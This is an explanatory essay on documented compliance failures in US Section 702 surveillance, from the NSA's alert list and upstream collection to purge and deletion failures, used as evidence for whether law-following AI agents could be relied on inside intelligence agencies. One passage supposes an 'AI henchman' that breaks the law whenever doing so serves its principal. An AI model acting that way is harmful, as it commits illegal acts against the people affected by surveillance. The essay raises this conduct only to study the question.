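# Compliance failures in Section 702 surveillance and what they show about law-following AI in intelligence agencies

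## Section 702, its rules and the question for AI agents

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies collect the emails, calls and other messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Many foreigners use American email and telephone companies, and the government can order those companies to hand over a target's messages. The agencies may not target Americans or anyone inside the United States, but they do collect messages between foreign targets and Americans. Many of the program's rules and compliance problems concern how the agencies handle those messages after collecting them.

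The program grew out of surveillance that President George W. Bush's administration ran outside FISA after the attacks of September 11, 2001. When the surveillance became public in 2005, the administration turned to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which Congress had created in 1978 to hear applications for this kind of surveillance, mostly in secret. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes what followed. In May 2007 the court began to decide for itself whether there was probable cause to link each target to terrorism. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and Congress responded with a temporary law in 2007 and with Section 702 in 2008. Since then the court has approved categories of intelligence and procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies have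 chosen the individual targets.

The government picked about 350,000 Section 702 targets in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). That year, 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief contained Section 702 information from the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the targeting. Congress has attached an expiry date to every renewal. The authority lapsed in June 2026, but court orders already in force at a lapse run until they expire. The rules below are those the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved in 2025.

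### One email, from collection to deletion

The following example is invented, but the steps in it are real. An engineer in a foreign capital buys parts for a missile program and has an account with an American email company. He writes to a supplier in Ohio about a shipment of valves.

Before the government can collect from a target's account, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence must have certified a category of intelligence that covers the target. The four categories are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, international drug trafficking. Each certification comes with targeting, querying and minimization procedures, which the court checks against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

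The targeting procedures govern whether the engineer can be targeted. An analyst who proposes his email address must reasonably believe that every known user of the address is a foreigner outside the United States and that the engineer is likely to have intelligence in a certified category. Every proposal goes to the NSA, where three specially trained analysts review it, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's public guide, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026). The analyst may not target the engineer as a pretext for reading the supplier's mail, a practice known as reverse targeting.

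The government then serves a directive on the email company, which can comply or contest it in court. The agencies receive the message to Ohio with everything else in the supplier's account. They call this incidental collection, and it includes the engineer's messages with the supplier but not the rest of her inbox. Nobody knows how many Americans' messages the agencies hold on this basis. The U.S. Intelligence Community concedes that it has found no accurate and repeatable way to estimate the rate of incidental collection, so published statistics count other things, such as searches and reports.

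Her email now sits in a database as unminimized data, which means that nobody has yet reviewed it and stripped out protected information. Four agencies can search data in this state, and they see very different amounts of it:

- The NSA collects most of it and has the widest access.
- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) receives a portion. The public figures give no percentage.
- The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which pools terrorism intelligence from across the government, sees only what comes in under the terrorism certification, so it would not have the engineer's mail.
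- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) receives data only on targets relevant to an open, full national security investigation, with narrow exceptions. In 2025 that was 3.02 percent of targets, or roughly 10,500 people.

If an FBI office had an open case on the engineer's purchasing network, the Ohio email would be in the FBI's systems too. The 3 percent figure is a poor guide to how many Americans are in the FBI's share, because it is a percentage of targets, not messages. A foreigner connected to an FBI investigation may well write to more Americans than the average target.

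An analyst finds the email by running a query, a search of already collected data using a term such as a name, phone number or email address. Searching for the engineer's address is an ordinary query, but searching for the supplier's is a U.S.-person query, which is subject to extra rules, because the address is reasonably likely to identify a specific U.S. person. U.S. persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States and associations made up largely of Americans. Neither query collects new data, but the search term determines whose messages an official reads.

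All four agencies work under the same three-part query standard. The analyst must intend to retrieve foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make the query reasonably likely to retrieve some, and design the query to avoid pulling in other material unnecessarily. Until 2024 the FBI could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes, but Congress has since cut that power back to a few exceptions.

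Suppose soldiers recover a phone from a terrorist on a foreign battlefield and find an American number in its contact list. An analyst searches for that number to see whether it appears in the messages of other targets. The query passes because its purpose is foreign intelligence, the contact list supplies the specific fact, and a single phone number is a narrow term. If the analyst searched only for the contact's surname, the purpose and facts would be just as good, but the query would fail on design because it would return messages about anyone with that name. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lists using a surname alone among the simple mistakes that can make a query improper.

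Ordinary software can check very little of this. It can perhaps distinguish a surname from a phone number, but it cannot determine why the analyst is searching or whether the phone really came from a battlefield.

The minimization procedures govern the remaining steps. If the analyst writes a report about the valves, it generally cannot identify the supplier to another agency unless her identity is necessary to understand the intelligence or assess its importance, or an exception applies, such as evidence of a crime kept for law enforcement. Otherwise the analyst must mask her name with something like "named U.S. person #1". Her name might well be necessary here, since an official who wants to stop the shipment has to know who is sending it. After a set period, the agencies must delete unminimized data, whatever the nationality of the people who wrote it, but this deadline does not apply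 to what an analyst has already put into a finished report.

### Who checks, and what they have to go on

The FISC reviews the whole package every year, including each agency's record of compliance, and sometimes requires changes. In February 2025 it refused to approve the NSA's and CIA's rules for searching and sharing the new drug-trafficking data, because they did not account for the statute's stricter test for information about Americans. It approved a revised version in April. Outside advisers, called *amici curiae* or friends of the court, give the judges a view from outside the government. Since 2024 the court has had to appoint at least one for each annual review, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or would be likely to cause undue delay.

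The National Security Division of the Justice Department, the FBI's parent department, does most of the line-by-line checking. Its lawyers examine a record of every targeting decision and every query that the FBI identifies as a U.S.-person query. At least every two months, they and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence review each agency that holds unminimized data.

Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, investigate particular problems. The Justice Department's inspector general, for example, published a review of FBI searches in October 2025. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs, reported on Section 702 in 2014, 2023 and 2026. Its staff wrote the 2026 report, and no quorum of the Board voted on it. Congress receives regular reports and decides whether to renew the law. Since 2024 some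 members have also had the right to attend the court's proceedings, but the Justice Department's procedures bar observers from taking notes and exclude them from the parts that disclose "protected information". The two senior members of the Senate Judiciary Committee objected to those limits in November 2025.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thinks no comparable program in US history has had closer oversight, and it may be right. But Section 702's overseers are less independent of one another than their number suggests, because nearly all of them start from what the agencies report. When the Board's staff wrote in 2026 that FBI searches now mostly follow the rules, they relied on the inspector general's review. The inspector general had based the same conclusion on reports from the National Security Division and the FBI, and the division had read logs that the FBI supplied.

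The footnotes of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board show that it depends on the FBI for some of its figures. Its source for the FBI's 3.02 percent share is a phone call with the FBI. When the Board's staff asked how a change in the FBI's software had affected searches for foreigners, the FBI could not supply the numbers, citing "the shutdown of a critical system and loss of personnel".

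Self-reporting still has some value. The agencies must promptly report every breach to the Justice Department, the court and Congress, even queries that went wrong because of a typing error, and the Board's staff see classified material that the public does not. But an agency can report only the breaches it has noticed. If its engineers misunderstand what their own system does, the agency will pass that misunderstanding on to the court in good faith.

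### Four controls in software

Overseers mostly review analysts' conduct after the fact, so the agencies have built parts of the rules into their systems to restrain analysts as they work, or at least to leave evidence for later. Four kinds of control matter to the compliance record since 2009.

FBI staff often search several databases at once from a single screen. Until the summer of 2021, these searches included Section 702 data unless the user opted out; now the user has to opt in. The new default prevents unintended searches of Section 702 data, but it doesn't stop a user who wants the data and wrongly believes, or pretends, that the rules allow the search.

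An approval gate holds a query until the user writes a justification or another person approves it. FBI staff now need a supervisor or an attorney to approve each U.S.-person query, except in emergencies, and the Deputy Director must approve terms connected with politicians or journalists. At the NSA, lawyers and compliance staff review an American's identifier before an analyst may use it to search the content of messages. The analyst must set out the facts first, and a reviewer can catch a mistake before the query runs. That matters most for a batch query, in which many terms run under one justification. If an analyst submits fifty phone numbers and two of them fail the standard, all fifty queries count as violations.

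The second reader, though, sees the facts as the analyst wrote them. The check also applies only when someone has recognized the search term as an American's, and an email address does not show its owner's nationality. Justice Department officials suspect that the forms and the wait for a lawyer now discourage some proper searches, though neither the department nor the FBI has studied this systematically.

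A query log records who searched for what, when and why. The statute requires the agencies to keep a record of every U.S.-person query term, and the FBI's entries include the written justification. A log may make people more careful, but it does not block improper searches. Its main use is to let reviewers find them afterward, so it needs to be complete. Software logs an action as a query only if its designers have classed it as one. If another function also searches the data and nobody has classed it as a query, the log omits those searches and reviewers have no record from which to reconstruct them.

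An audit compares logged queries with the rules. Seven FBI auditors review the bureau's U.S.-person queries each week, and Justice Department lawyers must review the same queries again within 180 days. The NSA uses both human reviewers and machine learning. The analyst may already have read the Ohio supplier's email by the time an auditor checks the query, so an audit cannot protect her from that search. It can catch a misunderstanding before the analyst repeats it many times, and it exposes the analyst to discipline. Audits are less effective against an analyst who lies well. Looking up a romantic interest is misconduct under the FBI's rules, but if the analyst invents a plausible lead to justify the search, the log entry may look much like an honest one, and the auditor would have to check the case file to tell the difference.

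The approval gate and the complete audit both depend on the FBI correctly identifying the search term as an American's. If it doesn't, the query can skip the gate, and only the audits that sample other searches remain. Adding more reviewers at the gate would not fix this, because these queries may not reach them.

### Law-following AI

These rules all apply to a human analyst. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, ask what should restrain an analyst that is itself software. They consider AI agents that can do any computer-based task as competently as a human expert, and one of their examples is an intelligence agent that gathers data from several sources, analyzes it and reports up the chain of command. A law-following AI is an agent of this kind designed to serve its principal, the person or institution it works for, but to refuse illegal acts even when the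 principal orders them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its principal more than it helps. They expect agents to read the law in ordinary language and reason about it much as a lawyer would, rather than follow a fixed list of rules that programmers have coded from statutes. They do not insist on perfect obedience to every law. Core constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs, matter most to them, and they think the case for law-following AI is strongest where an agent exercises government power.

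Such an agent could in principle apply the query standard to the facts of a case before it searches, which none of the four software controls can do. It is harder to say whether anyone should rely on it to do so inside an intelligence agency. The Section 702 record is useful evidence because agencies have for years assured a court that their systems would keep within legal limits, and judges and inspectors have later documented where the systems did and did not. What can we learn from that record about relying on AI agents to obey the law in secret agencies?

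Whether an AI agent would prevent breaches depends largely on what caused them. If analysts mostly misread or ignored the query standard, an agent that applied it faithfully would remove the main cause. If the breaches came more from databases that held data that should have been deleted, or from functions that nobody had recognized as queries, an agent working in the same systems would face the same problem, and could break the rules even while reasoning correctly from everything it had been given.

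## 2009 to 2017: NSA systems that did not work as the court had been told

Between 2009 and 2017, three judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, Reggie Walton, John Bates and Rosemary Collyer, each found that NSA systems did not work as the government had told the court. The government has since declassified much of what they wrote.

### The alert list

Walton's case was about telephone records, which the court began letting the NSA collect in bulk in May 2006 under FISA's business-records provision rather than Section 702. Nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating, many of them Americans. Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) that this alone would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse the government's request. The court had agreed because the government described the records as vital to counterterrorism and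 promised strict limits on access. An analyst could search the archive only with a phone number for which there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups.

The NSA already had a tool that did not fit this rule. Its counterterrorism analysts kept an alert list of phone numbers that interested them, and every day software compared the list with incoming records of Americans' calls and flagged matches. Analysts could examine the records further only for numbers that had met the suspicion standard, but since the program began the daily comparison had used every number on the list, approved or not. On January 15, 2009, the list held 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, about 11 percent, had been approved.

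The NSA explained that some of its staff had read the court's limits as applying only to "archived" data, meaning records already stored in certain databases. On that reading, the software could compare anything with the records as they arrived. Walton said this "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when and where to archive the records and so could have made the rule optional. The agency also said that its lawyers had approved the alert list because it resembled practices in other collection programs. Walton answered that, if so, the real mistake was treating these records like any others, which had little to do with the word "archived".

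The "archived" explanation also fits badly with the NSA's own reports to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In August 2006 the agency reported that the alert list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it met the suspicion standard. It repeated much the same description in every later report until December 2008. An attorney in the NSA's general counsel's office had drafted the description and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, but those who knew the program did not correct it. The NSA said that its lawyers and signals intelligence staff had understood the same terms differently without realizing it, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

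The list came up when Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA on January 9, 2009, according to the US government's *Memorandum of US* (2009). The government notified the court six days later.

Manual searches also used unapproved numbers. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records, without realizing they were searching those records, with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the suspicion standard. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that an analyst had to switch on access to the phone records and acknowledge doing so. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched with five more unapproved numbers. Two others used 280 between December 2008 and January 2009. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the new software was apparently fully in place by then. The switch evidently did not check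 whether a number was approved, and the NSA did not add a block on unapproved numbers until February 2009.

Walton no longer accepted a software fix as proof that a problem was solved. He pointed out that, in another case, the NSA had discovered in January 2009 that a filter meant to prevent excess collection had not worked since the site went live in July 2008. The NSA's unfinished review of the telephone system had also just found a second automated tool that had been searching for unapproved numbers since May 2006. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court therefore concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was following the rules.

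On March 2, 2009, he let the NSA keep collecting the records but barred its analysts from searching them for intelligence without the court's permission in each case, except to counter an imminent threat to life. Before regular access could resume, the NSA had to finish its review and swear that its tests had shown the fixes worked. In June he added more reporting requirements, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT*.

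### How upstream collection took in domestic messages

The NSA did a similar review of a program that collected data about internet communications and found that, since 2004, virtually every record had included some information the court had never authorized it to collect. Bates recalled both episodes in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011, because the government had just admitted to its third substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program in less than three years, this time about Section 702.

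It concerned upstream collection, in which the NSA intercepts messages as they cross the internet's main cables instead of getting them from an email company. At the time, upstream supplied about 9 percent of the more than 250 million internet communications the NSA acquired each year under Section 702. *Don't cite the Prism v. Upstream collection numbers* (Savage, 2017) warns against treating that share as current.

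An email company can hand over the contents of one account, but a device on a cable has to pick out messages from passing traffic. The NSA's devices searched for selectors, which are the email addresses and other identifiers of approved targets. They collected messages to and from a selector. They also collected messages between other people that mentioned one, a practice known as "about" collection. If two people other than the missile engineer exchanged an email with his address in its text, the NSA could collect it.

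In May 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court learned that the devices captured whole internet transactions rather than individual messages. A transaction is a set of data packets that a computer reassembles into something a user can read, and it can contain one email or many. Suppose the Ohio supplier opened her mailbox and her email company sent her twenty messages in one transaction. If one of them mentioned the engineer's address, the device would take all twenty, including her exchange with her dentist. The devices generally could not tell a single message from a bundle at the moment of capture. The NSA had been collecting this way since before the court first approved Section 702 collection in 2008.

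The NSA's technical filters, which were meant to keep out messages between people in the United States, could also miss single messages. An email usually travels in several legs, and the packets on each leg need only carry the network addresses of that leg's two ends. If an email from Ohio to Texas passes through a server in Frankfurt, a filter on the cable to Frankfurt finds one American address and one German one, which don't show that both correspondents are in the United States.

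The government described such captures as a failure of its technical means. Bates disagreed, finding that the devices were working as the NSA had set them up to work, and that because the NSA now knew they would capture domestic messages, it was acquiring those messages intentionally. He still upheld the targeting procedures. The statute forbids the NSA to intentionally acquire a message when it knows at the time that the sender and every recipient are in the United States, and the devices could not determine this for any particular message. In the view of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the NSA had circumvented the spirit of the law without breaking this part of it. The ruling is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to build legal limits into software, since on this point the collection was lawful only because the equipment could not recognize a domestic message.

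### An estimate built on ten bundles

Until 2011 the government had maintained that the NSA had never found a wholly domestic message in its upstream collection. To answer questions from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, NSA staff reviewed by hand a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions the agency had acquired in the first half of that year. About 90 percent were single messages. The court reported that the other 5,081 were bundles of messages, and that ten of those contained at least one wholly domestic message.

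Ten bundles scale up to roughly 2,600 across 13.25 million transactions in six months. Ten is a small number to extrapolate from, so the NSA gave a wide range, from 996 to 4,965. Bates doubled and rounded this range to between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles a year.

His larger figure, tens of thousands of domestic messages a year, has a weaker basis. The NSA had not checked whether any of the single messages in the sample were domestic. When the court raised the point, the agency replied that single messages should be less likely to be domestic than bundles were to contain a domestic message, and certainly no more likely. Bates therefore applied the rate from the bundles to the single messages:

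- Ten bundles out of 5,081 is 0.197 percent.
- Ninety percent of 13.25 million transactions is 11,925,000 single messages in six months.
- 0.197 percent of 11,925,000 is about 23,000, or 46,000 a year.

This figure is a rough ceiling because it uses the highest rate that the NSA thought possible. In a footnote, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote "as many as 46,000", but in the main text it said the NSA was "likely" acquiring tens of thousands, which is more than the arithmetic can support. The estimate could also be too low, because the NSA could not determine who or where the user was for 224 of the bundles, and Bates refused to assume that none of them held a domestic message. The NSA was clearly collecting domestic messages every year, probably thousands of them in bundles alone, after telling the court that it had never found one.

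Besides domestic messages, the bundles could include Americans' international messages, such as an email to a friend in Paris. To gauge the extent of the problem, Bates sorted the bundles by active user, the person whose account was sending or receiving the bundle.

| Active user | Bundles acquired per year |
|---|---|
| The target | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Someone else, in the United States | 7,000 to 8,000 |
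| Someone else, abroad | At least 1.3 million |
| Unknown | 97,000 to 140,000 |

When the active user is the target, every message in the bundle is presumably to or from the target. In a bundle belonging to someone else, only one message needs to be connected to the target, and the rest may be private correspondence of no intelligence value. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court calculated that even if only 1 percent of the bundles from other users abroad contained one message involving an American, that would add more than 10,000 such messages a year.

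### Why the court rejected the rules

Bates accepted that with its existing technology the NSA could not avoid collecting bundles, but he objected to what it planned to do with them.

The NSA proposed a banner on analysts' screens that would direct them to guidance on bundles. An analyst who wanted to use one message in a bundle would have to check that message. She would have no duty to deal with the others unless she recognized one as wholly domestic, in which case the NSA would delete the whole bundle. Otherwise the bundle would stay in the database for at least five years, with no mark to warn the next analyst who opened it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court doubted that analysts looking for foreign intelligence would be good at spotting domestic messages, because the NSA's own reviewers had found it hard even when that was their only task.

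Federal law requires procedures that minimize the retention of Americans' information, but Bates found that the NSA's procedures tended to maximize it. He held that they did not satisfy either FISA or the Fourth Amendment. He suggested that the NSA could mark the bundles, restrict them to specially trained analysts or delete them sooner. At a hearing, the government had agreed that marking would be better but had not yet determined whether it was feasible. Bates gave the government 30 days to correct the deficiencies, according to the national security law site Lawfare.

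The court approved new procedures on November 30, 2011, which Collyer later described in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017). The NSA had to segregate the bundles most likely to contain domestic messages and let only specially trained analysts open them. It generally had to delete bundles after two years instead of five. Analysts could no longer search upstream internet data with any term known to identify a U.S. person.

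That ban was narrower than the one in the NSA's earlier procedures, which had effectively barred U.S.-person queries of all Section 702 data. The procedures that Bates reviewed in 2011 allowed such queries, with internal approval, in everything except upstream. An analyst could obey the earlier rule by not searching for an American. Now she might have approval to search for the Ohio supplier's address, but she had to exclude upstream data, so she needed to know how the NSA had obtained the data each of her tools would search.

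### The banned queries

NSA analysts broke the ban repeatedly in 2015 and 2016, the years that reviewers later examined. The agency's inspector general first checked searches made in some NSA systems during the first three months of 2015, looking for identifiers of Americans targeted under Sections 704 and 705(b) of FISA, which cover surveillance of particular Americans abroad. He found that analysts had run those identifiers against upstream data despite the ban. The government has withheld the numbers of analysts, queries and identifiers, as Lawfare noted.

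The NSA's Office of Compliance for Operations also checked later periods, up to July 2016, and found more improper queries. Some involved Americans connected with terrorism-related events inside the United States. The preliminary results suggested that the problem was widespread in every period under review, although the inspector general found far fewer improper queries in early 2016 than a year before. Neither office could give a total number of improper queries. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court observed that their reviews left out systems that could search upstream data but did not connect to the NSA's query audit system. In March 2017, more than five years after the court approved the ban, the NSA was still completing its list of the systems that stored upstream data and the tools that could search it.

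The NSA called human error the primary cause but acknowledged that the design of its systems had contributed. Some tools searched several sets of data at once and included upstream data unless the analyst opted out. An analyst who forgot to opt out, or did not know she had to, broke the rule. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court thought an opt-in design would have been "more conducive to compliance", and the FBI later had trouble with a similar default. The NSA's emphasis on human error seems misplaced, because the tools' designers could have foreseen that busy analysts would sometimes forget an extra step needed to keep their searches lawful.

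Collyer also reported a separate incident involving another search tool, whose name is classified. Analysts had used it to run queries that broke the NSA's approval rule for U.S.-person queries. Some had not realized that they needed to exclude certain datasets, and others did not understand how to write a query that did so. The NSA examined queries run with the tool between November 2015 and May 2016 about Americans targeted under Sections 704 and 705(b), and estimated that about 85 percent of those queries did not comply.

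This figure, which did not come from the inspector general, covers six months of searches for people who were already surveillance targets under another authority, so it is not an error rate for the NSA's searches in general. Analysts may well have assumed that permission to target someone let them search for that person everywhere. Many of the queries repeated the same identifier over different dates, so the number of Americans affected would be smaller than the number of queries.

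Even so, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court saw no reason to think that those months were unusually bad, and the problem had existed since about 2012. The NSA could not estimate how many improper queries analysts had run with the tool in that time. It also could not identify which intelligence reports had drawn on those queries, because its reports cite the messages they use, not the searches that found them. The agency sent reminders and reworded a warning banner in the tool. In April 2017 the government told the court that these steps seemed to have worked, based on conversations with analysts and the absence of new violations.

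### Faulty labels and late reports

The alert list and the opt-out tools worked as designed, but a few NSA systems malfunctioned. From April 2015 to January 2016, an error in upstream collection caused the NSA to acquire messages from accounts that only partly matched an approved selector. The same error may have labeled some bundles as the target's own, which would have kept them out of the segregation that the court had relied on in 2011. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the NSA never trained any analysts to open the segregated bundles.

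In April 2017 the government disclosed another labeling error. The NSA had marked some upstream messages as data from email companies, in which U.S.-person queries were allowed. An analyst who excluded everything labeled upstream would still have searched those messages, and so would a law-following AI agent that relied on the labels, however well it understood the ban. An agent might have done better with the opt-out tools, since it could exclude upstream data every time. But it would have needed a list of the tools that searched that data, and the NSA did not have a complete one.

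To check that a proposed target was a foreigner abroad, NSA analysts had often relied on a tool that returned limited and sometimes misleading information. Collyer, writing for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, blamed the resulting mistakes mainly on analysts who had failed to pursue reasonable lines of inquiry. The NSA developed a better tool, but the court warned that it would not relieve analysts of that duty.

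Collyer's sharpest criticism was about late disclosure. On October 4, 2016, the court held a hearing on that year's Section 702 procedures and some compliance problems. The government did not mention that the inspector general and the compliance office were reviewing the banned queries. It told the court about the reviews on October 24, two days before the judge's deadline for a decision. At a second hearing on October 26, Collyer accused the NSA of an institutional "lack of candor" and called the matter "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue".

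The following June, Paul Morris, the NSA's deputy general counsel for operations, gave the agency's side to the Senate. He said that the NSA had reported the first query errors, he believed in 2015, and that the two offices were then still trying to establish the scope and scale of the problem. The surveillance blog emptywheel, which published this testimony in *NSA's Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer's Lack of Candor Accusations* (2017), put the delay in informing the court at ten months.

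Morris had a point, because the court did know about some improper queries before October 2016, though not how common they were. But an unfinished investigation is a poor reason not to tell the court. Collyer had already rejected a similar excuse for the government's eleven-month delay in reporting the mislabeled messages, which occurred partly because the NSA was working on remedies. She wrote that a preliminary notice exists to tell the court about a problem while the agency is still investigating or fixing it. The government also initially understated the 2015 collection error, telling the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that it could have affected about 1.3 percent of upstream internet collection before correcting this to about 3.7 percent.

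The NSA's internal checks eventually found the banned queries. Its inspector general and compliance staff had gathered evidence the court needed, but the agency did not pass it on in time for the first hearing.

### The end of "about" collection

Collyer would not approve the 2016 procedures until she knew more, so she extended the deadline to January 31, 2017. When the NSA said it could not answer her questions by then, the government asked for time until May 26, and she gave it until April 28. Existing surveillance continued because the law keeps the previous year's certifications in force during an extension.

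On March 30 the government proposed to stop "about" collection under Section 702. From then on the NSA could collect a message from the cables only if it was to or from a target, and a bundle only if the target was its active user. If the NSA acquired anything else, it would have to destroy it upon recognizing it and report the incident. The government chose this without an order from the court, after months of trying to find every system and tool that could breach the ban. The change meant giving up some useful intelligence, since in 2011 the government had told the court that it could acquire some valuable communications in no other way. Wheeler's *The NSA's 12-Year Struggle to Follow the Law* reports that the NSA still planned, in its overseas operations, to collect communications that merely mention a target.

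The change removed the reason for the ban on these queries, because the NSA would no longer collect the bundles that had worried Bates most, those belonging to people other than the target. On April 26, 2017, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the revised procedures and allowed U.S.-person queries of the newer, narrower upstream data, under the same approval rule as the rest of Section 702. Collyer added that this did not excuse the earlier violations.

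The NSA agreed to block analysts from accessing the upstream internet transactions it had collected up to March 17, 2017, and then to destroy them. The government said this could take up to a year.

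## 2013 to 2023: data kept or shared after the rules required its removal

Between 2013 and 2023, courts and watchdogs in the United States, Canada and Britain found intelligence agencies keeping or sharing data that their systems should have removed or masked. Agencies usually store a message in more than one place, so deleting every copy can be hard, even with a year to do it.

### How deletion works

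In 2015, the NSA's rules allowed it to keep Section 702 data for two or five years, depending on the type of data. Software was then supposed to delete it, a process known as age-off.

A purge removes data that the agency should not have collected or may not keep, whatever its age. Suppose the missile engineer flies to Chicago. Because he is now inside the United States, the NSA generally has to stop collecting his messages and delete those it acquired during the visit. It puts identifiers for those records on a Master Purge List, and each system that holds copies should then find and delete them.

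Removal doesn't start until someone notices that a target has entered the United States. NSA policy told analysts to review a target's messages soon after collection began and at regular intervals afterward. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reported in 2017 that analysts had followed the policy about 79 percent of the time for one kind of review and about 99 percent for the other in early 2016. The NSA had software that reminded analysts of overdue reviews, but only in one repository. The FBI and CIA had nothing comparable.

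By the time the engineer's message reaches the purge list, copies may also be in a second database, a specialized tool, a backup and an analyst's own files. In a case the court reviewed in 2015, access controls at the FBI had failed and let unauthorized users export FISA data, which each of them then had to delete. Anyone who opens a surviving copy can still read the full text, and may see no sign that the agency had to delete the original.

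The British statutes set out in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023) require agencies to destroy every copy of the data once there are no grounds for keeping it. The older statute counts extracts and summaries as copies if they reveal that they came from an interception. To destroy data is to make access to it impossible, so an agency has to know everywhere its data has gone in order to comply.

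### NSA tools that kept purged data

On July 13, 2015, the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that one NSA database had not been removing records on the purge list. On October 5 it reported that the NSA had removed them all, but on October 28 it reported that a technical malfunction had left the removal incomplete. The NSA had configured the database properly by October 30 and finished clearing the backlog in February 2016. Some records in the backlog had been on the purge list since 2011, so the NSA had kept them for about four years after it should have removed them.

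The July notice also covered two systems that had kept data the NSA should have purged or aged off. The NSA used both systems to keep its surveillance lawful. The *Government's Verified Response to the Court's Order Dated October 14, 2015* describes them, with heavy redactions. One helped staff investigate signs that someone had opened a targeted account from inside the United States. The other helped analysts avoid targeting people in the country or running prohibited searches for Americans.

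After a hearing on October 8, Judge Thomas Hogan ordered the government to justify this in writing. He asked how it was consistent with the NSA's procedures and with a law against using information that the government knows, or has reason to know, came from unauthorized electronic surveillance.

The government answered that the NSA needed some of this data to avoid repeating its mistakes. If the agency deleted every trace of the engineer's visit to Chicago, an analyst might target the same account again on the engineer's next trip. The NSA's procedures let it use information from domestic messages for "collection avoidance", and the agency had thought this covered both tools. The government also argued that the NSA could not tell which old alerts would prove useful, because it could not know its targets' travel plans.

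More than 90 percent of the alerts in 2014 were false alarms, so staff had good reason to want a record of how they had resolved earlier ones. But the U.S. government conceded that some of the data would probably never be useful, and its proposed fix suggests that the tools could have worked with much less. Under that fix, the NSA would apply the normal age-off dates and keep only a few specified fields from purged records. In the alert tool, only compliance and technical staff would see those fields, while analysts would see a notice that the NSA had purged the information.

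The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2015) had until November 12 to finish that year's review, and Hogan ruled on November 6. He identified some kinds of data that the government was not allowed to keep in the tools, including messages between lawyers and clients that contained neither foreign intelligence nor evidence of a crime. He ordered the government to explain why it was keeping other kinds. By September 2016, 14 months after the first notice, the NSA had deleted the old data that the law might have forbidden it to use.

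An AI agent that learned from its mistakes would face the same conflict. To avoid targeting the engineer on his next visit, it would have to keep some information about the last one, and someone would have to decide in advance which details it could retain.

### Purge scripts at the CIA

While investigating an unrelated incident from December 2016, the CIA discovered that a script used to identify messages for purging from a storage system had been missing some of them. It found similar faults elsewhere, and in late March 2017 it found a problem with age-off, the deletion of data whose retention period has ended. When the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled that April, the government had not said how long any of these faults had lasted. The court encouraged the government to check proactively that its automated processes worked.

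The NSA was also late in reporting incomplete purges. It filed one notice in February 2017 after a five-month delay, which it attributed to a reorganization of its offices and staff.

The NSA had listed the records in its database for deletion, so an AI agent with access to the purge list could have checked each record before using it. An agent at the CIA would have had no warning, because the script had failed to identify the messages for deletion.

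### Lawyers' messages and contractors at the FBI

If prosecutors charge a target with a federal crime, the people working on the case should not read what he tells his lawyer. Unless the Justice Department authorizes something else, the FBI must set up a review team with no role in the prosecution to read his messages first. When the team finds a privileged message about the charges, the court takes custody of the original and the FBI destroys all other copies except a restricted backup.

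The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had been concerned since 2014 about the FBI's failures to set up these teams. According to Hogan's 2015 opinion, the government said that individual agents had misunderstood the rule, for instance by thinking it did not apply while charges were under seal. More training and oversight revealed further cases. In one that the court described in 2017, the FBI set up a team more than two years late because the agent in charge did not know about the requirement until reading a reminder. In another, a lack of coordination between field offices delayed the team by about a month after a sealed complaint.

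The court thought that investigators had seen few, if any, privileged messages about the charges as a result. A law-following AI agent might have done better here than the FBI's agents because it would almost certainly have known the rule, but someone would still have had to tell it about the sealed charges.

In March 2016, Justice Department reviewers learned that the FBI had given raw FISA data, including Section 702 data, to an organization staffed largely by private contractors. The FBI wanted help with analysis, but the contractors could see far more than the work required, and they kept their access after finishing it. The FBI ended their access by April 18. Carelessness does not explain the sharing, because an agreement between agencies covered it, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court presumed that FBI lawyers had written or reviewed that agreement. Nobody told the court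 about the sharing until 2016. The public version of the court's opinion omits the date the access began.

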